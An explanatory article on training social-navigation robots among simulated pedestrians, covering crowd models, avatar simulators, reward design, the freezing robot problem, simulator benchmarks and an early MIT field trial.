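# Real-world trials of robots trained to move and work around simulated people

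## How robots practise around simulated people

Social navigation is robot movement that reaches a goal without worsening the experience of the people nearby. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor needs it, as does a household robot that follows its owner from room to room. The definition comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of a 2022 symposium. Under this definition, avoiding collisions is not enough, because a robot can touch nobody and still make people flatten themselves against the wall.

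Museum guides were among the first robots that had to move around people. RHINO led visitors around a museum in Bonn in 1997, and MINERVA did the same in Washington a year later. According to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), their software treated visitors as obstacles that would not respond to the robot. Such a robot can avoid collisions, but it tends to get in people's way. Many newer robots instead learn a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Much of this learning takes place among simulated people. Some are discs on a plane, moved by a program called a crowd simulator. Others are avatars, animated three-dimensional figures that walk around a simulated building.

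### Why developers simulate people

The most obvious reason to practise in simulation is safety, because a robot that is still learning moves badly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a policy over 10,000 practice runs through a simulated crowd. The robot picked a random move half the time at the start, and that share didn't fall to a tenth until the midpoint of training. It would be irresponsible to let a physical robot move this way in a busy hallway.

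Practising with simulated people is also cheaper than practising with real volunteers. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of furnished homes, built at Meta, in which a robot learns to find and follow a person. The training took about 200 million simulated steps, which four graphics processors completed in roughly four days by each running 24 copies of the virtual home at once. Real volunteers would have to be paid, briefed and protected, and they couldn't be copied to speed up the training.

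A simulator can also repeat a scene exactly, as often as needed, so developers can compare two policies in the same crowd. Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *SocNavBench* that it is nearly impossible to stage the same scene twice among passers-by. Telling recruited participants exactly where to walk doesn't solve the problem, because people who follow instructions stop walking naturally. Simulation also lets developers test a policy with one component switched off to find out what that component contributes.

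These are good reasons to begin in a simulator, but whether the simulated people behave like real ones depends on the rule that controls how they move.

### Three ways to move a simulated pedestrian

The social force model treats a walker as if forces were acting on it. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed it to explain how crowds flow, with no robots in mind. They stress that the forces are not physical pushes. They stand for a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, and they add up:

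$$\frac{d\vec{w}}{dt} = \frac{v^0\vec{e}-\vec{v}}{\tau} + \vec{F}_{\text{people}} + \vec{F}_{\text{walls}} + \vec{F}_{\text{attractions}} + \text{random variation}$$

Here $\vec{w}$ is the velocity the walker would like to have, which the model caps at a maximum speed. The first term on the right pulls the walker's actual velocity $\vec{v}$ back towards the desired speed $v^0$ in the direction of the goal, $\vec{e}$, within a relaxation time $\tau$. Other terms push the walker away from people and walls and pull the walker towards friends, street artists and shop windows. In their simulations, Helbing and Molnár drew the desired speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and set $\tau$ to half a second. They left out the attractions and the random variation for simplicity.

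In Helbing and Molnár's model, a walker at rest who wants to move at 1.34 metres per second is pulled forward at about 2.7 metres per second squared. A person standing directly ahead pushes back with about 0.13 metres per second squared at a distance of 1.2 metres, 0.9 at 0.6 metres and 2.6 at 0.3 metres. So the other person hardly affects the walker from across a corridor but brings them almost to a standstill at arm's length or less. The repelling zone around a moving person is an ellipse that points in the direction of travel, because that person needs room for the next step. Anything outside the walker's 200-degree field of view has half the effect. The model produced patterns seen in real crowds, such as lanes of people heading the same way and two groups taking turns through a doorway.

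ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) chooses a velocity for each walker. When two walkers are on a collision course, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent contact within a set time, and each walker makes half of that change. If the pair needs a sideways change of 0.4 metres per second, each contributes 0.2. When a walker has several neighbours, each neighbour adds a limit of this kind, and the walker takes the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity. It repeats the calculation a moment later. The walkers exchange no messages. The method relies on the reciprocity assumption, which is that the other party will also give way.

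Chen and colleagues used ORCA to control their simulated crowd. They placed people at random on a circle with a radius of four metres and sent each one to the opposite side, so that everyone met near the middle. To make people behave slightly differently, they varied ORCA's settings for each one. They could also make the robot "visible", in which case people avoided it as they avoided each other, or "invisible", in which case people avoided only each other.

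The programmer decides whether a pedestrian governed by social forces or by ORCA reacts to the robot, by choosing whether the robot counts as one of the pedestrian's neighbours. A policy trained with pedestrians who react learns to move among people who make room for the robot. If the pedestrians don't react, the robot has to do all the avoiding.

In trajectory replay, simulated people follow the recorded paths of real pedestrians. Biswas and colleagues built 33 test scenes from two public collections of recordings, ETH and UCY. Their simulator plays the walks back at the original speed, and the pedestrians never react to the robot. If the robot runs into one, the program logs a collision and the pedestrian carries on along the recorded path. But replay preserves real human movement that simple rules reproduce poorly, including groups that stay together and people who pace up and down or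 stand and wait.

Biswas and colleagues defend SocNavBench's use of simulated pedestrians who don't react to the robot. They argue that the people in the recordings walked where they wanted with no robot around, and that a considerate robot should leave those paths undisturbed. Any collision or close pass in the replay therefore marks a place where the robot would probably have forced someone to deviate. This is a reasonable standard for testing, which is SocNavBench's purpose, but it is harsher than the one people apply to each other, since two people who meet in a corridor usually both shift a little. A robot that expects no such cooperation may stall because it predicts that people will block every path, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

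Most training crowds follow a single reactive rule. *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) names social forces and ORCA as the usual choices and proposes training robots among pedestrians who follow different strategies. Mavrogiannis and colleagues found that most of the recent work they reviewed used ORCA both to train and to test policies.

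### How a home avatar is built

Simulated people can be plain discs when a robot is learning to cross a plaza, but a household robot that sees through a camera needs them to look like people. Earlier home simulators offered little of this realism. iGibson 2.0, for example, slid rigid human figures along fixed tracks. Habitat 3.0 goes much further, and its avatars show how much human detail a fast simulator keeps.

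The body comes from SMPL-X, a statistical model of human shape and posture. Ten numbers describe a person's build, and another 109 describe the pose of the body, hands and face. Puig and colleagues computed and stored twelve bodies in advance (four male, four female and four neutral). Each has a skeleton, which the simulator uses to check for collisions, and a skin, which only affects what the camera sees. To save time, the skin doesn't change shape with the pose the way flesh does when a real arm bends.

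For walking, a path planner works out a route around the furniture and breaks it into waypoints. The avatar turns on the spot, as a rigid whole, until it faces the next waypoint, then moves forward. For the leg movement, the developers took a recording from AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture data, and trimmed it to one left step and one right step. The simulator loops that clip until the avatar reaches the waypoint and turns toward the next one.

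Avatars reach for objects using a table of stored poses. For each body, the developers used a program named VPoser to compute poses in which one hand touches a given point near the body while the feet stay in place. When the avatar has to pick up a cup, the simulator draws a straight line from the hand to the cup and blends the nearest stored poses along the way. When the hand arrives, the cup attaches to it, and the simulator models neither grip nor weight. The method fails when the target is too close to the body or too far from it.

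The simulator produces about 1,190 frames per second with one avatar and one robot, and 1,345 with two robots, when it runs 16 homes on a single graphics processor. Training runs of hundreds of millions of steps need this kind of speed.

An avatar with one looped gait doesn't limp, shuffle, sidestep or break into a run. It can only stop, turn and walk forward, so it never rounds a corner in a curve. It doesn't stumble when something bumps it. When the robot's task is to follow the avatar, the avatar doesn't respond to the robot either. A script sends it by the shortest path to one random point after another, and contact with the robot ends the run. In the second task in Habitat 3.0, robot and avatar tidy a house together. Some avatars in this task use their own learned policy to decide which object to fetch next, but their legs and arms still move in the same limited way.

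Puig and colleagues acknowledge that the set of motions is small, and they note that the SMPL-X format would accept many others, including new motion-capture recordings. Still, a policy trained with this version of the avatar has practised around only that small set.

### Learning by example and by reward

Developers mostly teach a policy through imitation learning, in which the robot copies demonstrations, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error. They often combine the two. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total score. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys the many navigation systems that learn this way with deep neural networks.

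Chen and colleagues first trained the network to imitate 3,000 recorded runs in which ORCA, the rule that also controlled the simulated people, steered the robot. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning over the 10,000 practice runs. At each moment the robot chose among 80 moves, which combined five speeds with sixteen directions. This second stage took about ten hours on an ordinary desktop processor.

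The score is the reward, and it is where developers write down what they want from the robot. Chen and colleagues adopted a simple one from earlier work. With $d$ as the smallest gap between the robot and any person during a time step, in metres:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (collision)} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

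Passing a person at 10 centimetres incurs a penalty of 0.05 per time step, and passing at 20 centimetres incurs none. The reward also favours speed by discounting later rewards. For a robot whose preferred speed is one metre per second, every second of delay multiplies the value of the goal by 0.9. At the outset, arriving after ten seconds is therefore worth 0.35, and arriving after twelve is worth 0.28. Waiting two seconds for somebody to pass lowers the value by about 0.07, which is more than the penalty for one time step spent 10 centimetres from that person, though a longer close pass would be penalised more. The reward thus determines how much time the robot must save to offset the penalty for passing close to someone, and the policy will pass close when it saves more than that.

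Other developers score their robots differently. In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), the robot earns 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for a collision, and starts losing points once it comes within 0.9 metres of a person or an obstacle. It also loses points for sharp turns and earns small rewards for progress along the way. In *EmoBipedNav* (2025), which uses a two-legged robot, the distance depends on the pedestrian's mood: 0.2 metres for a happy person, 0.35 for a neutral one and 0.5 for someone in a negative mood. Heavier penalties for intrusion made that robot intrude less often in simulation, but also made it slower and more cautious. Its developers used trial and error to reach a compromise they call suboptimal.

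In Habitat 3.0's following task, the robot earns 2 points per step while it stays between one and two metres from the avatar. Outside that range, it earns points for backing away or catching up as needed. It earns extra points for facing the avatar. In the tidying task, the robot gets 10 points for finishing and 5 for each object it picks up or puts in place, and it loses 5 if it collides with its partner, which also ends the run. The tidying reward has no term for distance, so the robot loses no points for passing close to its partner at full speed.

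### Personal space, discomfort and near-collisions

The distances in these rewards seem arbitrary compared with those that people keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward Hall described personal space as a set of rings around the body, and roboticists have adopted his figures. Francis and colleagues use 0.45 metres as the limit of intimate distance and 1.2 metres as the limit of personal distance. Chen's penalty begins at 0.2 metres, well inside the intimate zone, while the one in *NavIsaacLab* begins within the personal zone.

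Hall's rings are a rough guide. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe later models in which the zone is egg-shaped, because people value the space in front of them more than the space beside or behind. The zone also shrinks in some settings. For example, people in a lift put up with distances that would be odd in an empty lobby. A robot that always kept 1.2 metres from people could not pass them in a narrow corridor.

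Francis and colleagues treat comfort as the absence of annoyance or stress caused by a robot, so measuring it properly requires people, who can rate the robot or show by their behaviour that it bothers them. Simulated people feel nothing, so simulator studies measure distance instead. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) lists a common measure, which counts a case of discomfort whenever the robot comes within 0.5 metres of a person without colliding. The paper also describes the familiar reward, which penalises the robot for closeness only within 0.2 metres. A robot trained on that reward and graded on that measure would lose marks for coming between 0.2 and 0.5 metres from a person, which its training never discouraged.

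A near-collision is a pass without contact that falls below a stated threshold. The threshold can be a distance or a time to collision, which is the time left before contact if the robot and the person both keep their speed and direction. If they are 2.3 metres apart and heading straight for each other, the robot at 1 metre per second and the person at 1.3, the time to collision is one second. The two measures can give different results, because a robot moving slowly past somebody's elbow is close but has plenty of time, while one heading fast towards a person three metres away may have very little. Counts of near-collisions from two studies are comparable only if both used the same threshold.

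### From the simulator to real people

Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot. The transfer is "zero-shot" if the policy gets no further training after simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A policy can transfer well despite a large reality gap if it is robust to the simulator's errors.

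Much of the reality gap concerns friction, motors, batteries and cameras, most of which engineers can measure on a bench. Robots that work near people also face a behavioural realism gap, the difference between how simulated and real people act near a robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually model people as agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a policy may learn to exploit this simplification.

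Researchers look for the effects of that gap in several kinds of study. A field trial takes place among people who have not been recruited and are going about their own business. A deployment is similar, but runs in an office or campus building where the occupants know about the robot and grow used to it. A laboratory trial puts recruited participants in an arranged setting. In a staged interaction, robots move among recruits at a loosely structured social occasion, such as a party. In a human-in-the-loop test, a real person makes the decisions for a simulated body, using a keyboard and mouse or a virtual-reality headset.

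## What simulated people get wrong: theory and simulator tests

How well a robot moves among people depends partly on how much room it expects them to make. If it expects too little, it stalls or takes long detours, and if it expects too much, it heads for gaps that don't open. A policy trained in simulation learns this expectation from the simulated people.

### How a robot freezes

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, traced the freezing robot problem to planners that predict each person's path separately. Such a planner measures each person's position and walking speed, then projects their path a few seconds ahead. Because people don't hold a steady course, it surrounds each predicted position with a region where the person might be. The regions grow as the planner predicts further ahead, since it has no new measurements to shrink them. The planner then searches for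 a route that avoids all the regions. In a dense enough crowd, they merge into a barrier, and the robot stops or takes a more or less arbitrary path.

A simple calculation shows how fast the regions can grow. Suppose the robot knows a walker's position with a standard deviation of $\sigma_x$ and the walker's velocity with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$. If the velocity stays constant, the uncertainty about the walker's position after $t$ seconds is

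$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_v^2 t^2}$$

With $\sigma_x$ at 0.1 metres and $\sigma_v$ at 0.3 metres per second, the standard deviation is 0.32 metres after one second and 0.91 metres after three. At three seconds, a planner that stays two standard deviations away on either side must avoid a strip 3.6 metres wide, so one person can block an ordinary corridor. The filter Trautman describes also allows for random accelerations, which make the regions spread even faster.

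To keep robots from freezing, some researchers built more accurate models of individual walkers. Others held the uncertainty in their predictions at the level of the sensor's measurement error, on the grounds that the robot will replan a moment later anyway. Trautman accepts that this works in a sparse crowd, but argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows each person's future path exactly. If several people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths fill the corridor and the planner finds no gap. The people would in fact move apart to let the robot through, but the prediction misses this because it doesn't account for the robot's effect on them.

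The robot must then try to go around the whole group. During one run in a university dining hall, Trautman's robot hit a wall while trying to keep clear of people who were comfortably passing between one another. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a navigation method meant to prevent freezing, repeats the point that perfect prediction doesn't help without a model of cooperation.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that this problem can arise with just one person, not only in a packed crowd. If that person is close or approaching fast, a robot that ignores their ability to adjust may stop for no good reason or swerve much harder than it needs to.

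### Planning for cooperation

People get through crowds because they adjust to each other. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) gives three examples: a pedestrian keeps up speed because a gap is about to open, another slows down to let someone cross, and two people make way for an oncoming group by going around it. *Collision Avoidance With Multiple Walkers* (Meerhoff, Pettré and colleagues, 2018) describes avoidance between walkers as reciprocal, with each person continually watching and responding.

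Trautman's answer to freezing is to have the robot predict its own path and other people's paths together. For a robot path $f^R$ and one person's path $f$, an early version of the method scores each pair of paths as follows:

$$p(f^R, f) \;\propto\; p(f^R)\; p(f)\; \prod_{\tau=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\left(f^R(\tau)-f(\tau)\right)^2/2\gamma}\right)$$

The first two terms measure how plausible each path is by itself. The product compares the robot's and the person's positions at every time step $\tau$ and drops to zero if they would be in the same place at the same moment. The setting $\gamma$ determines how much distance they should keep. Two paths that each bend a little can therefore score better than two straight paths that collide. The robot takes the first step of its path in the best pair, then observes again and recalculates.

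*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) reports that a planner that modelled the robot and people separately was about three times less safe than one that modelled them jointly, at densities of one to seven people per ten square metres.

Vemula and colleagues object that the interaction term is written by hand, so it may not produce very human-like paths. They learned the interaction from recordings of real pedestrians. Their program divides the area around a walker into a grid, counts the neighbours in each cell, and learns how those counts relate to the walker's velocity. It also infers where each person is heading from their path so far. On the ETH recordings, it predicted longer-term paths more accurately than a leading earlier method. This makes the cooperation more realistic, but the program learned how people cooperate with other people.

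Joint prediction is also extremely expensive. Mavrogiannis and colleagues consider seven agents, each of which can move in one of eight directions at each of 20 time steps, for a total of three seconds. One agent has $8^{20}$ possible paths, or about a billion billion. A planner that predicts the agents separately has seven such sets to deal with. A joint planner has to combine every path of one agent with every path of all the others:

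$$\left(8^{20}\right)^7 = 8^{140} \approx 3 \times 10^{126}$$

No computer can check them all, so planners draw samples. According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, even a million joint samples consistently produced unsafe and inefficient plans, although the samples came from informed estimates of where each agent wanted to go.

In the 2017 paper, Trautman simplifies the problem to whether agents pass each other on the left or the right, which leaves on the order of $2^7$, or 128, combinations for seven people. Mavrogiannis and colleagues caution that efficient methods of this kind find plans that are better than similar plans, but don't guarantee that they are better than very different ones.

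A policy trained by reinforcement learning drives using what it learned during training about how the simulated people respond, rather than searching through joint paths as it goes. Mavrogiannis and colleagues expect the complexity of that search to shift to training, making it more demanding. A more important consequence for real-world trials is that the robot's expectations about cooperation can be only as accurate as the simulated crowd it trained in.

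### When the other person doesn't give way

Crowd simulators usually assume that everyone follows the same rule and knows where all their neighbours are and how they are moving. Mavrogiannis and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic. Under ORCA, the geometric rule that splits each avoidance manoeuvre in half, every walker also does their share. Real pedestrians may be in a hurry, want more space than others or be looking at their phones.

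Suppose a robot and a person, each modelled as a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres, approach each other head-on. To pass, their centres must be 0.6 metres apart sideways. The gap between them is 4.8 metres and closes at 2.4 metres per second, so they have two seconds before contact. Under the reciprocity assumption, each expects to move 0.3 metres sideways, at 0.15 metres per second. If the person is reading a message and doesn't move aside, and the robot sticks to its original plan, their centres will be only 0.3 metres apart sideways and they will collide.

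Most robots replan many times a second, which recovers part of the shortfall. Each time, the robot works out how much offset is still missing and takes on half of it, because it still counts on the walker for the rest. If it does this continuously and treats two seconds as the deadline, the offset still missing after $t$ seconds is

$$m(t) = 0.6\sqrt{1 - t/2}$$

After one second, 0.42 metres are still missing. After a second and a half, 0.30 metres are missing, and the robot has doubled its sideways speed to 0.30 metres per second. With a tenth of a second left, it would need to move at 0.67 metres per second. In this calculation the robot just avoids a collision, but a physical robot needs time to accelerate, and many wheeled robots can't slide sideways at all. A real robot would probably swerve late and pass narrowly, or have a glancing collision if it is slow to respond. A robot that expected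 no help could have moved over at a steady 0.30 metres per second from the start.

Trautman calls this kind of failure overaggressive, the opposite of freezing. An overaggressive robot overestimates how much people will cooperate, while an overcautious one underestimates it. The same planner can make both mistakes if it meets a considerate group and then someone who isn't paying attention.

Inattentive walkers aren't rare. *The incidence of pedestrian distraction at urban intersections* cites an earlier count of 1,102 people at high-risk crossings, in which 7.3 per cent were texting and 6.2 per cent were talking on the phone. Some of them would still notice a robot, so these figures indicate only how often the problem could arise.

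Even pedestrians who are paying attention can misjudge which side the other will take. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) study these encounters in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a similar problem between people and robots. The robot fails to predict the person and moves in a way that surprises them, which makes their reaction even harder to predict.

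### What happens when the pedestrians change

If a policy learns what to expect from simulated people, its performance should change when different people replace them. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on an unusually large scale in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*. They collected 44 first-person walking-tour videos from 29 cities and extracted a map of the walkable ground and the path of each visible pedestrian. They turned 20-second clips into practice scenes, in which the robot starts near where the person filming was and has to reach a point at least 15 metres further along that person's route.

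Wang and colleagues trained three policies for 30 million steps each, using a different kind of simulated pedestrian for each policy. Replayed pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. Social-force pedestrians head along their recorded paths but move away from the robot and from each other. The third kind is controlled by Trajectron++, a program that predicts a pedestrian's next moves and takes the robot's movements into account. Wang and colleagues trained this program on the same videos. They then tested each policy with all three kinds of pedestrian, on 2,155 episodes from cities that didn't appear in training.

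The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal and, in brackets, the share that ended in a collision with a pedestrian.

| Pedestrians in training | Test with replayed pedestrians | Test with social-force pedestrians | Test with Trajectron++ pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 91.4% (4.4%) | 93.4% (1.8%) | 91.9% (4.1%) |
| Social force | 75.6% (21.1%) | 88.7% (7.6%) | 75.5% (21.8%) |
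| Trajectron++ | 90.0% (5.7%) | 93.3% (2.3%) | 91.3% (5.2%) |

A policy trained with social-force pedestrians had a collision rate of 7.6 per cent when tested with the same kind of pedestrians, and almost three times that when tested with replayed pedestrians. This is what one would expect if the robot had learned to rely on people to move out of its way.

Reliance on cooperation can't be the whole explanation, though. Trajectron++ pedestrians also react to the robot, yet a policy trained with them was nearly as good as one trained with replayed pedestrians. And the policy trained with social-force pedestrians did just as badly among Trajectron++ pedestrians as among replayed ones. That policy may have adapted to the specific way social-force pedestrians yield, which neither of the other kinds reproduces.

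The variety of training videos also seems to matter. Training the replay policy on all the videos rather than a quarter of them raised its success rate from 81.8 to 91.4 per cent of episodes and cut the share in which it hit a pedestrian from 13.5 to 4.4 per cent. Collisions with walls and other fixed obstacles showed no such steady decline, which suggests that the robot mainly learned about people from the extra footage.

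Wang and colleagues also moved the policies to Arena, a separate simulator with four detailed street scenes and up to 14 pedestrians at a time. For this test they trained each version for 200 million steps. The replay policy reached its goal in 81.2 per cent of the 160 scenarios, the Trajectron++ policy in 70.0 per cent and the social-force policy in 58.1 per cent. The social-force policy hit a pedestrian in 39.4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13.8 per cent for the replay policy.

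The replay policy did best in Arena, even though Arena's pedestrians follow the social force model and another policy had trained with pedestrians of that kind. Two simulators can evidently use the same model and still produce crowds that are quite different for a robot. The streets and the simulated robot also differed, so the pedestrians may not account for the whole result. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned model such as Trajectron++ smooths out rare encounters and accumulates errors as it runs, while replay keeps the original speeds, crossings and hesitations, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The replay policy also did best in a small set of runs on a physical robot.

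These results favour replay over the study's two alternatives, and they weaken the common assumption that simulated crowds must be more realistic for training if they respond to the robot. But a better reactive model might outperform replay, so the results don't show that robots should practise with people who never react.

### Careless walkers and walkers who stop

Another way to make a simulated crowd more demanding is to add people who behave badly. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to imitate 11 hours of recorded driving on a busy university campus. For most of that time, an automatic controller kept the robot on a set path, and a human operator could override it to deal with pedestrians. Han and colleagues then tested the policy in a simulator with ORCA pedestrians. A third of these were "aggressive", meant to represent people looking at their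 phones or deliberately challenging the robot.

The test had 27 scenarios, one for every combination of three paths, one to three people standing in the way, and zero, three or six people walking around. Ratatouille succeeded in 98.1 per cent of 108 episodes, compared with 27.8 per cent for a plain imitation policy trained on the same recordings.

Han and colleagues created the aggressive walkers by greatly reducing ORCA's safety margin, so these walkers pass closer to the robot but still do their share of the avoiding. No walker in this crowd leaves all the avoiding to the robot, as the one in the head-on example does. Nine of the 27 scenarios contain no moving people, and most walkers in the others are regular ones. Han and colleagues report no separate score for encounters with aggressive walkers. The 98.1 per cent therefore shows that the policy copes with a mixed ORCA crowd, but gives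 little idea of how it would deal with someone who ignores the robot.

People also stop without warning, to read a sign or answer a call. In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined such pauses with OmniNavBench, a benchmark set in simulated homes, offices and shops. Robots carry out instructions with several parts, such as finding an object and then following a person. Each scene with moving people contains one or two, who walk scripted routes at about one metre per second. The researchers classified the robot's behaviour during a pedestrian's pause as waiting correctly, abandoning the person, intruding on their space or overshooting. They compared four published navigation models with human operators who steered the robot by remote control.

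| Who controlled the robot | Waited correctly | Abandoned the person | Intruded | Overshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 81.8% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| OmniNav | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Uni-NaVid | 29.4% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| MTU3D | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| PoliFormer | 13.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |

The operators waited correctly more than twice as often as the best model. The table also shows that distance alone is a poor measure of good behaviour. PoliFormer never intruded during a pause, mostly because it had moved away, so a benchmark that counted only intrusions would rank it above the human operators.

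Sun and colleagues don't give the number of pauses behind these percentages. Figures such as 37.5 and 62.5 per cent could come from as few as eight pauses per model, so the differences between the models may mean very little. The gap between the models and the operators is more convincing, because all four models fall well short of the operators.

The pauses also don't explain all of the failures. The models had no extra training for this benchmark, and the highest success rate on complete instructions was under 9 per cent. A robot that often loses track of its task will also do so when somebody stops. Even so, pausing is one of the simplest things a pedestrian can do, and a robot trained among simulated people who never stop has no chance to learn how to wait.

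### Why a simulator cannot validate its own people

Swapping one kind of simulated pedestrian for another shows how much a policy depends on the kind used, but not which kind is closest to real people, because everything the simulator contains about people came from its developers. If they trained and tested a robot with overly polite pedestrians, the robot would score highly and nothing in the results would look wrong.

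Recordings bring in outside information, but they show only what pedestrians did without this robot present. Nobody can tell from a video how those pedestrians would have reacted to the robot, which is what matters most here. In the videos that Wang and colleagues used, some pedestrians presumably also made room for the person with the camera. Since the robot travels along roughly the same route, it may benefit from the space they left for that person.

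A reactive model relies on a guess about how people respond. Developers can check that guess against recordings of crowds, as Vemula and colleagues did, but this only tests how people respond to each other. They may treat a robot differently. When Han and colleagues were collecting data on campus, some pedestrians intentionally blocked the robot's path and others walked beside it.

Even the definition of a collision needs checking against real events. Wang and colleagues replaced the robot's path in their simulator with the recorded path of the person with the camera. That person had walked the route in real life and presumably bumped into few people, if any, yet the simulator classed only 72 per cent of the episodes as free of collisions and registered contact with a pedestrian in 21 per cent. By the same measure, the robot was much better at avoiding people than the person was. The person's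 high collision count is probably due in part to errors in the positions recovered from video and to the size of the simulated robot's body, which is 0.7 metres long and 0.5 metres wide.

Han and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between simulated and real people by repeating their simulator test with four to six real people on closely matching paths. Ratatouille's success rate fell from 98.1 per cent in the simulator to 79 per cent, while the plain imitation policy's rose from 27.8 to 38 per cent. The simulator tests ranked the two policies correctly but greatly exaggerated Ratatouille's lead. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the people, because each policy had only 24 real episodes and the simulator left out sensor noise and processing delays.

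## Field trials among passers-by

The people in Han and colleagues' comparison walked paths that the researchers had chosen. Passers-by in a field trial choose their own paths, and they may be late for a lecture or curious about the robot. This makes a field trial the most direct check on whether a robot learned the right expectations from simulated people. But researchers can't control how many people the robot meets, and many researchers don't count them.

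### The MIT trial of 2017

An early trial at MIT is still better documented than most later ones. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a policy named SA-CADRL (socially aware collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning). They noted that people follow simple customs such as passing on the right, but that nobody can specify exactly when or how sharply a polite pedestrian turns. Because it is much easier to specify what such a pedestrian doesn't do, they penalised impolite behaviour and left the rest to the learning process.

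Copies of the policy controlled the simulated people. The policy relies on a neural network to estimate how quickly an agent will reach its goal from a given situation. Each agent has data on its own goal and preferred speed, but only on the position, velocity and size of its neighbours. To choose a move, it predicts, for each of a set of possible velocities, where everyone would be a moment later if the neighbours kept moving as they are. It then picks the velocity with the best predicted outcome.

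For each training round, the program placed two to four agents at random and let them all use the current network. Their radii ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 metres and their preferred speeds from 0.3 to 1.8 metres per second, to resemble pedestrians. The program then used the resulting paths to correct the network's estimates. At least nine in ten of the random scenes were easy, with agents heading more or less straight for their goals. To make sure the network also trained on hard cases, the program stored runs that ended in collisions separately and sampled from both sets. Three thousand rounds took about nine hours.

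This training takes the reciprocity assumption further than ORCA does, because the neighbour also makes decisions exactly as the robot would.

Agents that train together develop habits that may not match human ones. In an earlier version of the method, two identical agents passed each other on the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds tended to pass on the left. With four agents and no penalty for breaking social norms, the agents tended to pass and overtake on the right, which mixes two opposite conventions.

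Chen, Everett and colleagues corrected this with an extra penalty. An agent loses points for passing on the wrong side when all of these conditions hold for its nearest neighbour:

$$d_g > 3, \qquad 1 < \tilde{p}_x < 4, \qquad -2 < \tilde{p}_y < 0, \qquad |\tilde{\phi} - \psi| > \tfrac{3\pi}{4}$$

Here $d_g$ is the agent's distance to its goal, $\tilde{p}_x$ is how far ahead the neighbour is and $\tilde{p}_y$ is how far to the left, all in metres. The last condition requires their headings to differ by more than 135 degrees, so they are coming towards each other. Since $\tilde{p}_y$ is negative, the neighbour is on the agent's right, and the agent is about to pass on the left. The agent loses points until it moves over. Similar zones discourage overtaking on the right and crossing on the wrong side.

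The zones don't have to be exact, because the penalty only has to break the tie between two equally quick ways around. When the researchers made the zones 30 per cent smaller, learning took about 1,250 rounds instead of 700, but the final behaviour hardly changed. Larger zones could make the training unstable.

An agent that has learned to pass on the left rarely discovers passing on the right through small random deviations, because a run can last several hundred steps. The program therefore mirrored some runs, turning left passes into right passes. Without mirroring, some policies still used the wrong side after 2,000 rounds.

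In 200 random tests with four agents, the finished policy followed the right-handed convention in 88 per cent of passes, 71 per cent of crossings and 70 per cent of overtakings. It broke the convention when following it would have taken too long.

For the field trial, the researchers installed this policy on a wheeled robot about knee-high. A separate planner found a route around walls and furniture and set an intermediate target within five metres. Other software marked the directions free of obstacles. Ten times a second, the policy chose a speed and one of these directions.

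The robot drove to ten random goals, with an average of more than 50 metres between consecutive goals. Its nominal speed was 1.2 metres per second, about average walking pace. An average of 10.2 people per minute came within two metres of it. They were part of the building's normal traffic, including tourists and students between lectures, and none worked on the project. A safety driver walked about five metres behind the robot and never intervened.

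Chen, Everett and colleagues write that the robot kept a safe distance from pedestrians and generally respected social norms. They don't give the distances or say how often it broke those norms. They also report no ratings from passers-by, so the trial doesn't show whether the robot annoyed anyone. MIT News' *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* adds that the trial took place in MIT's Stata Center, and that the robot drove for 20 minutes at a time and avoided all collisions.

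### What ten runs without an intervention show

A record of no interventions means more when there were more chances for something to go wrong. The paper doesn't give the total distance or duration, but ten trips of 50 metres add up to 500 metres, which takes about seven minutes at 1.2 metres per second. At 10.2 people per minute, the robot had about 70 close encounters in that time.

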